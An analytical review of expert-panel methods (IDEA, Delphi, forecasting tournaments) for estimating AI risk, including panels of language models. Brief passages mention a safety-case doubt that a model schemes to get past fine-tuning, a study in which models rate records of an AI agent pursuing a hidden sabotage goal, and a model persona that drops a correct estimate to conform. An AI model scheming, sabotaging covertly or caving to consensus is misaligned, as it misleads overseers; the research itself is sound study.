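Tests of the IDEA protocol come closer to what safety reviewers do, because they use technical questions. The Great Barrier Reef study by Hemming and colleagues compared both private estimates and group averages before and after discussion. Thirteen of its fourteen questions eventually had answers. The other, on turtle strandings, had none because the authorities changed how they collected the data.

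Hemming and colleagues calculated the group averages for both rounds from only the 58 people who completed both, so that dropouts wouldn't distort the results. Both the group averages and individual judgements were more accurate in the second round, and a group's average was almost always more accurate than individuals' judgements. Since everyone answered before the discussion, the study supports IDEA's second round but doesn't, by itself, show that recording judgements first helps.

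Their measure of error is worth a closer look because it affects how large an improvement appears. They put every best guess, and the truth, on a scale from 0 (the lowest guess anyone gave) to 1 (the highest). If *b* is a guess on that scale and *x* is the truth, then:

error = |log₁₀[(*x* + 1)/(*b* + 1)]|

Suppose the guesses for starfish ran from 0 to 60 per tow. The survey found 0.14. The person who mistakenly wrote 60 would have an error of 0.300, almost the maximum, and correcting the guess to 0.6 would reduce the error to 0.003. A guess of 4, nearly thirty times too high, would have an error of only 0.027. One extreme guess makes the errors of all the others look small, so correcting it looks like a huge gain, while large differences between the remaining guesses barely change the error.

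For a more practical measure, Hemming and colleagues set a minimum size of change that would matter for each question. The Australian Institute of Marine Science regards 0.22 starfish per tow as the start of an outbreak. The corrected estimate of 0.6, down from 60, was still above that level, so a manager relying on it would have prepared for an outbreak that the survey did not find. An AI developer could similarly check how often discussion moves an estimate across the level at which the developer would add a safeguard.

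Hemming and colleagues counted how often the truth fell inside each person's 80% range. With thirteen questions, a well-calibrated person's ranges should contain the truth ten or eleven times, and one more success raises the rate by nearly eight points. One person's change between rounds is therefore mostly noise, and a fair comparison has to pool many people. They scored the width of the ranges separately, as the Classical Model does. A panel has clearly improved only if its ranges contain the truth more often without becoming wider, or become narrower without missing it more often.

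*Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement* (Hanea, McBride and colleagues, 2017) also tested IDEA, using forecasts of geopolitical events. The protocol performed well against an equally weighted average of probabilities and against a prediction market, where people bet on outcomes and the prices serve as forecasts. The test compared the complete protocol with these alternatives, so it did not isolate the effect of private first answers from the effects of discussion and revision.

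The repliCATS project, led from the University of Melbourne, used IDEA to judge published research. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* (2023), Wintle and colleagues gave 25 claims from the social and behavioural sciences to five groups of five people. Participants estimated the probability that a repeat of each study would find a statistically significant effect in the same direction. Other researchers had already run these repeats, so the estimates could be checked against the results. Participants were right 84% of the time.

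This closely resembles judging a safety case, because people read technical evidence, gave a probability that a claim was true and explained their reasons. Marcoci and colleagues, who helped to develop IDEA, cite the project's work as evidence that the protocol produces accurate predictions about replication. But all five groups used the protocol, so the 84% doesn't show how well they would have done if they had talked first or not talked at all. With only 25 claims, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 64% and 95%. The 84% is also hard to interpret without a baseline. If 15 of the claims had replicated, for example, someone who said "yes" to every one would have scored 60% without reading anything.

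A replication is an imperfect test of experts' judgements because it may fail if it is too small or differs from the original study in some important way. Still, it gives researchers an outcome to compare those judgements with, which they seldom have for estimates of harm from AI.

### Grant panels and conference reviews

Science funders and conferences run panels that are much like safety reviews. Experts read documents, write down scores, discuss them and then reach a decision. Nobody knows for certain which decisions were correct, so most studies of these panels measure agreement among reviewers rather than accuracy.

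Fogelholm and colleagues (2012), in *Panel discussion does not improve reliability of peer review for medical research grant proposals*, had two panels review the same 65 applications. They measured agreement between the panels using both the scores each panel settled on after discussion and plain averages of the scores reviewers had given beforehand. Their measure was kappa, which, like the alpha in the mental health study, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.23 in both cases, so discussion made the panels no more consistent with each other than averaging did.

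Two panels that give an application very different scores can't both be right about it, so a low kappa puts some limit on how accurate the panels can be. Even a high kappa would not have shown that either panel was right, since both could have shared a prejudice against unusual ideas.

Discussion may even make panels disagree more with one another. Pier and colleagues (2017) recruited experienced reviewers for the US National Institutes of Health and had four panels discuss the same pool of grant applications. Members of the same panel agreed more after talking, but the panels agreed less with one another. For example, two panels of three might give an application first scores of 2, 4 and 6, and of 3, 4 and 5, so that both average 4. If everyone on the first panel then settles on a 3 and everyone on the second on a 5, each panel is unanimous but their averages differ by two points.

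Pier and colleagues linked this partly to reviewers discussing what the scores mean, such as whether a colleague's criticisms fit the score they gave. Each panel can develop its own scoring standard this way. A funder with one panel would see three experts agree fully, with no sign that another panel would have decided differently. The reviewers' initial scores would have shown more accurately how uncertain the decision was. AI developers who convene a single panel face the same problem.

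Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested whether the first person to speak in a discussion sways the others. *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions* covered 1,544 papers and 2,797 reviewers at a leading machine-learning conference. Reviewers wrote their reviews before any discussion. The organisers then randomly chose whether to ask a reviewer with a favourable or an unfavourable view of a paper to open the discussion. The trial found no evidence that papers with a favourable opener were accepted more often.

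This is encouraging evidence for having people commit to a view before they talk, and it fits Deutsch and Gerard's finding that people resist social pressure more when they have written down their answers. But every reviewer had written first, so the result may owe more to the online format, or to reviewers caring little about who posts first. To separate these explanations, a conference would have to let some randomly chosen reviewers join the discussion before writing anything. It would also need a later measure of which papers deserved acceptance, because reviewers who resist a first speaker may be resisting someone who is right.

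## Panels of human experts on AI risk

Researchers have tried several of these procedures on AI risk, with panels ranging from seven people to several hundred. Most of the questions were about harm that hasn't happened, so nobody can say yet which answers were right. But where researchers kept the first answers, anyone can see how experts changed their minds after hearing from each other. Some panels also forecast the pace of AI progress, and some of those forecasts have already proved right or wrong.

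### A pilot on AI-assisted malware

SaferAI, a research organisation that builds numerical models of AI risk, has published an unusually detailed record of one small panel. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour online workshop for cybersecurity experts. In the workshop's scenario, a criminal group has used targeted emails to get into a large company's systems and now must create and install malware. Professional forecasters in another study had put the group's chance of doing this without AI at 25%, and the organisers gave every expert that figure.

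The experts then considered five tasks from Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, in order of difficulty. The fastest human team had needed seven minutes for the easiest and five and a half hours for the hardest. For each task, the experts estimated the criminals' chance of success if this was the hardest task the criminals' AI model could solve. They had seven and a half minutes to read about the task and enter a first estimate in an online spreadsheet, then five minutes to look at each other's estimates and discuss them, and two and a half minutes to enter a final estimate. They worked in two groups, with people from the same organisation in different groups.

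These are their estimates in per cent, with the experts in the same order throughout.

| Task | Group A, before | Group A, after | Group B, before | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30, 28, 35, 27 | 28, 29, 28, 28 | 25, 75, 25.5 | 25.5, 30, 25.5 |
| 2 | 55, 40, 35, 42 | 45, 41, 35, 45 | 27, 25.1, 30 | 27, 28, 28 |
| 3 | 40, –, 30, 50 | 40, –, 32, 45 | 30, –, 30 | 30, –, 30 |
| 4 | 55, –, 40, 60 | 60, –, 55, 60 | 35, –, 32 | 33, –, 33 |
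| 5 | 65, –, 70, 75 | 70, –, 70, 75 | 37, –, 38 | 38, –, 38 |

One person in each group has no estimates after the second task. Eleven experts had agreed to take part, but two could not attend and two left after the first hour. Murray and colleagues also removed the answers of two experts who had misunderstood the question. These absences and exclusions would explain why the table has seven experts but only five complete sets of answers. If so, the published record omits the removed answers, and readers can't check how much difference the exclusions made.

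### Agreement within groups and between them

On the first task, one member of Group B initially estimated 75%, while the other two estimated 25% and 25.5%. After the discussion, the first expert's estimate fell to 30%. The same expert initially estimated only 25.1% on the second, harder task, which suggests that the 75% came from a misunderstanding that the discussion cleared up. Using the median would have had much the same effect as the discussion. The mean of all seven estimates fell from 35% to 28%, but the median was 28% both before and after.

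In the fourth task, by contrast, the members of each group came closer to agreement, but the gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 percentage points to 25. Group A's estimates ranged from 40% to 60% at first and from 55% to 60% at the end. Both members of Group B settled on 33%.

| Task | Group A's range, before and after | Gap between group averages, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8, then 1 | 12 (B higher), then 1 (A higher) |
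| 2 | 20, then 10 | 16, then 14 |
| 3 | 20, then 13 | 10, then 9 |
| 4 | 20, then 5 | 18, then 25 |
| 5 | 10, then 5 | 33, then 34 |

Group A's range shrank on every task, but the gap between the groups narrowed on three tasks and widened on two. So the pilot doesn't show that discussion generally makes groups diverge. Most of the widening on the fourth task came from one expert in a group of three, whose move from 40% to 55% alone raised the group's average by five points.

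The groups had settled on different arguments. Group A thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI model able to solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that the puzzles were too self-contained to be good evidence about real attacks, which involve many connected problems, and that few criminals would know how to use a model well. Since neither group heard the other's discussion, Group A never had to answer Group B's objection to the puzzles. An organiser could ask each group to send its reasons to the other before the final estimates.

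On the hardest task, the three members of Group A gave final estimates of 70–75%, and both members of Group B gave 38%. As with the grant panels in the previous section, either group alone would have seemed to show that experts agreed. The average of all five estimates is 58%, although nobody's estimate was between 38% and 70%. That average also depends on the group sizes, and would have been about 51% if Group A had had two members and Group B three, with the same group averages. A developer would learn more from seeing both groups' estimates and that they disagreed about whether solving puzzles shows an ability to carry out real attacks.

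Some of the disagreement may have come from an unclear question. Experts asked how well the company was defended and how long the criminals had, and the question didn't specify whether the model could solve the task reliably or only once. Murray and colleagues noticed that people were making slightly different assumptions. They recommend more detailed scenarios, and tests that resemble the real activity more closely than hacking puzzles do.

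The experts gave a single probability each time, without a range or a confidence level, so the pilot can't show whether experts who were more confident in their first estimates changed them less. It also can't show whether the discussions made anyone's estimates more accurate, because nobody knows the criminals' true chance of success.

### First answers that follow earlier discussions

On the fifth task, the groups' estimates were already 33 points apart before discussion. By then, every expert had been through four discussions with the same colleagues, so the gap is not independent evidence that the groups disagreed. One member of Group B wrote that, "from discussion", they should be asking whether the puzzle was "representative of a real network environment" and worrying less about whether it was hard. This expert's first estimate already included the group's argument, even though the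 group had not yet discussed task five.

Only the first estimates on the first task came before any discussion of the tasks. In those estimates, the groups were about five points apart among the five experts who answered everything. Harder tasks may have brought out a difference of opinion that existed from the start, or the discussions may have created it. The pilot can't separate these explanations because later tasks were harder and also followed more discussion. Some experts also said they felt they should raise their estimate each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

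The variance formula from the case for averaging shows how much one conversation can reduce independence. Suppose five reviewers' errors on the first question are independent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. During the discussion they adopt a common argument, which adds a shared random error to all their answers to the next question, also with a standard deviation of 10 points. Half the variance of each reviewer's error is now shared, so the correlation is 0.5. The five reviewers are then equivalent to about 1.7 independent reviewers, down from five on the first question, even though they answered both questions in private.

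An organiser can avoid this by collecting first answers to every question before any discussion begins. Giving groups the questions in different orders would also help to separate the effect of the questions from the effect of discussion. A developer that uses the same staff to review successive models will find the problem harder to avoid, because the staff will have discussed the last model and probably share a view of what its test results meant.

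### Disagreeing with the group

SaferAI's larger cyber study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, December 2025), did collect all the first answers before the discussion. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. The experts considered criminals attacking smaller companies with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. They followed the IDEA protocol, and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, led the online discussion. The researchers also put the questions to AI models.

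Answering the protocol's four questions for every estimate takes a lot of work. The scenario had ten risk factors, such as the number of attackers and their chance of success at each step. Having experts judge every factor at five levels of AI ability would have required 200 numbers and 50 explanations in each round. To reduce the load, the researchers left out factors where attackers already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

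The individual answers revealed some oddities that an average would have hidden. One expert gave a value only a third of the starting figure for attackers without AI, which Murray and colleagues suspect the expert had overlooked. Another gave the same answer for one factor at every level of AI ability. Experts also disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because a probability can't go above 100%, while estimates of quantities like these have no upper limit.

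The researchers then examined whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. They ranked each expert's answers by the width of the range and by the distance of the best guess from the average, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means that the expert's ranges always widened as their distance from the average grew, and 0 means no relationship. This correlation, which Murray and colleagues call "coherence to consensus", varied from 0.08 to 0.8 among the nine experts and averaged 0.38.

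The measure is based on the idea that people who disagree with equally well-informed colleagues should suspect that they may be wrong themselves. But an expert can follow this advice perfectly and still be wrong every time. Suppose two experts, Hana and Ivan, answer three questions, and on each one the group's average is 50% and the correct answer is 20%.

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Coherence |
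|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hana's best guess and range | 52% (47–57%) | 58% (48–68%) | 70% (50–90%) | 1 |
| Ivan's best guess and range | 45% (15–75%) | 35% (15–55%) | 20% (15–25%) | −1 |

Hana widens her range whenever she moves away from the group, but none of her ranges contains the truth. Ivan becomes more certain as he moves away, and all of his ranges contain it. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not test calibration, since all nine experts could be far from the truth.

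The assumption that colleagues are equally well informed also fails when a panel is most useful. A reviewer who has personally broken through a safeguard has good reason to disagree with everyone else and give a narrow range, but doing so would count against them under this measure.

Differences of scale could also have raised the correlations. An estimate of thousands of attackers tends to have a wider range, and to be further from the average in absolute terms, than an estimate of a probability. Unless the researchers rescaled the answers or analysed each factor separately, even an expert who ignored the group could have a positive correlation.

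### Three rounds with 272 experts

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger Delphi study from September to November 2025, reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts, of whom 214 completed all three rounds. For most questions, the experts judged only the risks they knew about from a list of 24, so each risk had between 34 and 163 judges.

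Each expert estimated how severe a risk would be over the next five years by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels of harm. The highest level, catastrophic, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy. Experts also used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable different groups and industries were to each risk and how responsible each group was for addressing it.

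Between rounds, participants saw charts of everyone's ratings and could read anonymous comments, with a summary at the top. An AI model wrote at least some of these summaries. The experts could therefore see reasons as well as ratings, and some of them argued back. One was surprised that so few others thought the arts and recreation sector was at high risk from toxic content. Another asked whether the survey meant all the harm from biased AI systems or only the harm beyond what would happen without them. Experts who assumed different answers to this question could give different ratings without disagreeing about AI.

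In the second and third rounds, the form was pre-filled with each person's earlier answers. This saved a lot of effort, because each risk required 28 ratings and two severity estimates. But someone who skipped a question would look the same as someone who had reconsidered their answer and kept it. The Great Barrier Reef study avoided this by giving participants a blank form for the second round.

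Neither the paper nor MIT's public summary, *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gives a figure for how far ratings moved between rounds. The data are public, so other researchers could calculate it, but they would need to follow the same people through all three rounds because agreement can also grow when people drop out. Suppose seven of ten experts rate a risk 4 and the other three rate it 1. If two of those three leave, the share giving a 4 rises from 70% to 88% although nobody has changed their mind.

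Saeri and colleagues defined consensus on the vulnerability and responsibility ratings as at least 90% of ratings falling within one point of the median and more than 60% falling exactly on it. One of the paper's supplements gives the second figure as 50%. If 55 of 100 experts gave a rating of 4, 37 gave 3 or 5, and the other 8 gave lower ratings, the panel would have reached consensus under the 50% threshold but not the 60% threshold.

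The panel reached consensus on 81% of the vulnerability ratings with a median of 5, but on only 14% of those with a median of 3. The experts may have agreed more about extreme cases, but the consensus rule could also have contributed to the difference. A median of 5 means that at least half the experts chose 5, so the 50% condition is almost always met. The median can be 3 even when most experts chose another rating. However, the 90% condition is stricter at the top of the scale, because only ratings of 4 and 5 count as close enough.

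Saeri and colleagues regard disagreement about vulnerability as mostly factual and disagreement about responsibility as mostly a matter of values, so even full consensus would mean something different on each question.

For severity, the researchers reported averages rather than requiring consensus. Assuming no new efforts to reduce the risks, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities. The headline of MIT's summary states that 18 risks "carry ≥10% probability of catastrophic outcomes", while the paper more carefully describes these figures as a summary of what experts believe.

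The 95% interval around the 21.5% average runs from 16.9% to 26.4%. It shows how much the average might change with another sample of similar experts, but doesn't account for an error they all share. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than other experts, and that people may be especially worried about their own field.

An average can also hide how divided the panel is. If 80 experts put the chance of catastrophe at 5% and 20 put it at 85%, the mean is 21% and the median is 5%. Saeri and colleagues report that their experts differed sharply on the probability of catastrophic outcomes. They also describe their results as consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", which is a loose test because an estimate of 10% passes if the other forecast is anything from 1% to 100%.

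### Four months of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-month tournament in 2022 in which 169 superforecasters and experts made forecasts and could try to persuade each other. They made forecasts individually before working in teams. The organisers designed the incentives to reward both accurate predictions and written arguments that made other people's predictions more accurate.

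Experts and superforecasters in the tournament barely converged in their views about the danger from AI, despite months of argument. A machine-written summary in the Longterm Wiki reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, about eight times the median superforecaster's 0.38%. In SaferAI's pilot, by contrast, people moved towards their colleagues' views within five minutes. The tournament shows that long discussion doesn't always produce agreement, which makes simple conformity less of a worry, but it didn't settle which group had the better case.

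Nobody can score those extinction forecasts yet, but the participants also answered questions about the near future, 38 of which had known outcomes by mid-2025. The superforecasters and experts had performed about equally well overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Both groups underestimated AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that language models scored much higher than participants had predicted on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and that the superforecasters were further off. According to the Longterm Wiki, the superforecasters had given the AI advances that later happened an average probability of 9.7%, while the experts had given them 24.6%. For an event that happens, these probabilities give Brier scores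 of 0.82 and 0.57, both much worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

This comparison exaggerates the forecasters' mistakes because it includes only advances that happened. Suppose a forecaster gives ten possible advances a 10% chance each and one of them happens. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but looks badly wrong to anyone who counts only that one. The comparison also favours whichever group gives higher probabilities. The test scores are closely related too, since a better language model tends to score higher on all of them, so missing three of them may amount to one mistake about the pace of progress.

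The result still gives some reason to question the superforecasters' low estimate of extinction risk, if they based it on expecting slow progress. It can't show that the experts' 3% is more accurate, because faster progress on tests doesn't establish how likely advanced AI is to kill everyone.

### When most forecasters expect too little

The same institute now surveys experts, superforecasters and the public regularly through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, divided the variation in the experts' forecasts into two parts:

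total variance = average variance of each expert's own forecast + variance between experts

The first part is how unsure the experts are individually, and the second is how much they disagree. Each made up roughly half of the total. Suppose half the experts expect a model to score 20 on a test, the other half expect 40, and each expert's forecast has a standard deviation of 10. Both parts then have a variance of 100, and the combined forecast has an average of 30 and a standard deviation of about 14. A report that gave only the experts' best guesses, or only one expert's range, would leave out half the variance. First-pass judgements that include a range preserve both parts.

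Neither half includes an error that everyone shares. If the model scores 70, the combined forecast is wrong by 40 points, nearly three times its standard deviation.

The panel seems to have made a similar error in 2026. The median expert predicted that the best AI system would score 14% on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, that year and 33% by the end of 2030. Based on results published since the survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. This is one test, and the median doesn't show how many experts were close, but the error is in the same direction as in the 2022 tournament.

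Different kinds of people can share such an error. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a later survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which experts, superforecasters and the public predicted the length of software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. This agreement is weak evidence that the forecasts are right, because all three groups may have started from the figure at the time, 1.5 hours, and roughly doubled it.

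Discussion could correct an error like this if a panelist knows something the others don't. An AI company's staff, for instance, may have seen results from an unreleased model. But the experts already had access to a more extreme view. Murphy and colleagues report that nearly all the panel's forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. The experts may have been right to discount those warnings, which go well beyond a test score, but repeating them in a meeting would probably not have changed many minds.

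The tournament's participants still underestimated AI progress after months of discussion. The discussion may have reduced their error or made it worse. To find out, researchers would have to compare the accuracy of each participant's first individual forecasts with that of their final ones, on the questions that now have answers.

An organiser can limit the damage by asking about the danger separately from the pace of progress. In a Forecasting Research Institute survey from May and June 2026, forecasters estimated the chance of AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, first assuming slow progress to 2030 and then assuming rapid progress. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median expert's answer under each assumption.

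| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A reader who thinks rapid progress is more likely than the experts do can weight these figures differently. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities and rapid progress had a 10% chance, the risk by 2100 would be 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%, or 2.8%. With a 50% chance of rapid progress, it would be 6%. SaferAI's panels similarly asked about an AI model that could solve a particular task, so their experts didn't have to predict when such a model would exist.

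The experts could still share an error about how dangerous a given level of AI would be, and their estimates also depend heavily on how a survey defines harm. In the same survey, experts and superforecasters gave at most a one-in-four chance that, by 2031, AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion in damage. The 272 experts in the earlier Delphi gave almost as high a chance, 21.5%, to a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities alone by 2030, even though the Delphi's threshold was a million deaths instead of 50. The Delphi also counted harms such as the collapse of democracy and reported a mean instead of a median, so the two figures may be less inconsistent than they look. A developer choosing between the two figures would first have to decide which harms it wanted to know about.

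## Panels of AI models as reviewers

A researcher can start the same language model afresh any number of times, let some copies discuss a question while others answer alone, or change one sentence of the question and repeat the whole exercise. People can't answer afresh after a discussion, because they remember it. Running a panel of models also takes little time or money. Lorenz and Fritz (2026) note in *Scalable Delphi* that a three-round Delphi study with people typically takes three to four months. They repeated SaferAI's malware pilot with a panel of models in five minutes, for $1.69.

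Some researchers hope that model panels can stand in for human experts. Others use them to learn what discussion does to a group.

### Fifty experts from one model

Barrett and colleagues wanted probabilities for the doubts in a safety case about cyber misuse. They ran 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and gave each copy one of 40 professional roles, such as macroeconomist or regulatory policy analyst. The copies went through up to five Delphi rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below 10 points.

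The final figure was an average that gave more weight to copies whose answers changed less between rounds, which penalizes copies for correcting mistakes. An expert in SaferAI's pilot seems to have noticed a misreading and moved from 75% to 30%. A copy that moved from 30% to 31% would count 45 times as much as one that made the expert's correction.

Barrett and colleagues tested the method on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, even though the humans could use more recent information. But a panel can be well calibrated without being able to tell likely events from unlikely ones. The copies tended to disagree more on questions that the panel got wrong, but this result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.053).

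The panel then judged eight doubts about the safety case. It gave seven of them probabilities between 62% and 73%, and gave 19% to the doubt that a model might scheme to get past fine-tuning. When Barrett and colleagues ran the procedure ten times, the answers had standard deviations of only 4 to 7 points. They regard this consistency as a strength, but a model that had learned something false would repeat it just as consistently.

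Even this variation is larger than fifty independent answers should produce. If the answers within a run had a standard deviation of 10 points, their average would have a standard deviation of only about 1.4 points between runs (10/√50). The answers within each run may have been correlated, or a few of them may have carried most of the weight in the average.

### Tests with known answers

Lorenz and Fritz had one model play five personas, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. Their full procedure also follows Delphi, with another copy of the model writing the summary between rounds.

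They tested accuracy on three cybersecurity benchmarks with published results. Each time, they hid one AI agent's success rate, gave the panel the other agents' rates and descriptions, and asked it to estimate the hidden rate. Estimates from panels run on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true rates. Their average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 points, compared with 12 to 20 from always guessing the average of the other agents.

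These tests used a single private round, so they measure the accuracy of averaged first answers and can't show whether the later steps of Delphi help. The correlations also depend on what the panel has to distinguish. On one benchmark the correlation was at least 0.95 overall but 0.71 within each type of task, because part of the overall figure came from predicting that agents fix flaws more often than they find them.

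When Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations fell to 0.30, −0.22 and −0.40. The negative values can arise because leaving out a strong agent lowers the average of the rest. If a panel's estimates stay near that average, they will be lowest when the true figure is highest.

On one benchmark, the panels' largest error came when the hidden agent outperformed every agent they had seen. Safety reviewers often face this situation, since a new model may be better than all its predecessors. The personas' ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

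### Comparing models with human experts

In the repeat of SaferAI's malware pilot, the GPT-5.1 panel's estimates differed from those of human Group A by an average of 5 points, and the Opus 4.1 panel's by 12.8. The two human groups differed by 16.6 points, so a panel that closely matches Group A must be far from Group B. Because nobody knows which group was right, agreement with Group A is weak evidence of accuracy.

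Models can also agree with each other but disagree with people. Lorenz and Fritz used two panels of models to repeat a study in which 22 scientists estimated how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels. For 2050, under strong warming, both model panels gave a median of about 65 mm, roughly half the scientists' figure of 120 mm. Someone who saw only the model panels' estimates might have taken their agreement as confirmation.

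In SaferAI's larger study of ransomware, the worksheet stated that 30% of victims pay and that the average payment among those who do is $550,000. In each model panel, four of the five personas multiplied these figures and started from $165,000. The human experts and the fifth persona started from $550,000, as intended.

On the Opus 4.1 panel, that fifth persona first answered $575,000. After receiving a summary that described one estimate as notably higher than the rest, it cut its answer to $275,000 and explained, "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom. Should moderate downward." Its counterpart on GPT-5.1 kept its answer and pointed out that the others were probably mixing two quantities. When Lorenz and Fritz then reworded the question and ran it again, every persona's first answer was within 6% of $550,000.

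The original question asked for the average across all successful attacks, so the majority's reading was defensible. The first answers showed that the question was ambiguous, but this was less clear from the Opus panel's second-round answers. With human experts, the organiser would have had to reconvene the panel to find out whether clearer wording solved the problem.

### Why the first spread is more useful

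On the ransomware questions, personas run on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average in the first round and by 0.5 after the summary. The same persona run on different models differed by 4.8 points at first and 4.4 afterwards. Lorenz and Fritz conclude that the first-round spread and the disagreement between models are better signs of uncertainty than the final spread.

This is plausible, because the personas' disagreement shrank by four-fifths between rounds even though they received no new evidence, only summaries of reasons that the same model had produced. However, Lorenz and Fritz could not check whether a wide first-round spread went with larger errors, because these questions have no known answers. The closest to a direct test is Barrett and colleagues' borderline result on forecasting. Lorenz and Fritz also caution that the spread within a panel shows which questions are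 more uncertain, but not how uncertain they are.

### When sharing reasons improves forecasts

In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) tested whether models forecast better after reading each other's reasons. They used three-member panels and 202 Metaculus questions with known outcomes. Some panels combined GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, while others had three copies of one model. Each member made a forecast, read all three forecasts and the reasons for them, then forecast again. The members of a panel had the same background facts in half of the conditions and different ones in the other half.

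Each panel's score was the log loss of its median forecast, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to what happened. Lower scores are better, and a panel that always answered 50% would score 0.693.

| Panel | Background facts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 |
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 |
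| Three copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 |

Only the improvement in the second row was statistically significant (p = 0.017), and it would not remain significant after a strict correction for running four tests. It was also small. Log loss fell from 0.501 to 0.481, which corresponds to raising the typical probability given to the true outcome from 60.6% to 61.8%. The comparison is demanding, though, because the panel's second median had to improve on the median of its own first answers.

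Schneider and Schramm expected the largest gain when each model knew something the others didn't, as in a hidden profile. But the background facts did not significantly improve forecasts even before the models shared anything, so pooling them could add little. The experiment therefore can't show whether discussion helps a panel combine different evidence, though it does show a small benefit from combining different models.

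### Private answers before and after discussion

*The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026) adapted Navajas's earlier experiments with small discussion groups. Small models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google answered privately, then tried to reach a consensus by exchanging short messages over up to ten rounds. In three of the four studies, they answered privately again after the discussion.

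The tasks were to estimate the number of disks in a jar, predict which papers a conference had accepted, detect sabotage by an AI agent, and forecast football results at the 2026 World Cup. On all four tasks, the groups' agreed answers were more accurate than the average of their members' first answers. For the jars, squared error on a logarithmic scale was 0.195 for that average and 0.164 for the agreed answer. Models that were shown only each other's numbers also improved, but less than models that discussed their answers.

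The sabotage study is the closest to an AI safety review. The models read 50 records of an agent's work, half of which involved a hidden malicious goal, and rated how suspicious each was from 0 to 10. Discussion made the ratings more accurate on 19 of the 25 malicious records. Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues left the harmless records out of this analysis because the models had rated nearly all of them as safe before discussion. With only malicious records, any rise in suspicion counts as an improvement, even if discussion makes the models more suspicious of everything. The ratings of the harmless records are some evidence against this, since the highest average among them was 2.7 before discussion and 2.8 after it.

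After discussing the sabotage records, the models privately repeated the group's answer in 417 of 447 cases. These second private answers therefore added little to the record, and an organiser who kept only them would have lost nearly all of the original disagreement. On the disk task, however, the second private answers were slightly more accurate than the consensus.

Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues also ran groups of three copies of one model on the disk and conference tasks. After discussion, these groups were not significantly more accurate than the average of their first answers. Mixed groups were less accurate than the best single model on three of the four tasks. Google's model was the best at counting disks and forecasting football but the worst at detecting sabotage, so an organiser would have had to test the models first to know which one to rely on.

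### When agents don't voice their dissent

A private answer given during a discussion can show whether someone who joined the majority had changed their mind. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Discussion Gains Less When Dissent Is Withheld*, collected public and private answers from teams of copies of one model. In each round, an agent posted a recommendation and at most one clue for the others to see. The researchers also asked it separately, with the same information, for an answer that they told it nobody would see.

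Their model of these discussions uses three rates. The withholding rate, *c*, is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the majority publicly gives the majority's answer in the next round. The internalisation rate, *a*, is how often its private answer then changes too. The correction rate, *g*, is the net rate at which openly stated disagreement moves agents towards the right answer.

Suppose only a few agents in a large team are right. In each round, a fraction *ca* of them adopt the wrong answer, while those who speak up win over others at a net rate of (1 − *c*)*g*. The number of agents who are right is therefore multiplied each round by:

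1 − *ca* + (1 − *c*)*g*

The minority grows when the withholding rate, *c*, is below *g*/(*g* + *a*). For example, if *a* is 0.5 and *g* is 0.6, the critical withholding rate is 0.55. At a rate of 0.3, the minority grows by 27% a round, and at 0.7 it shrinks by 17%. Chance would affect the outcome much more in a panel of five than in the large team assumed in this calculation.

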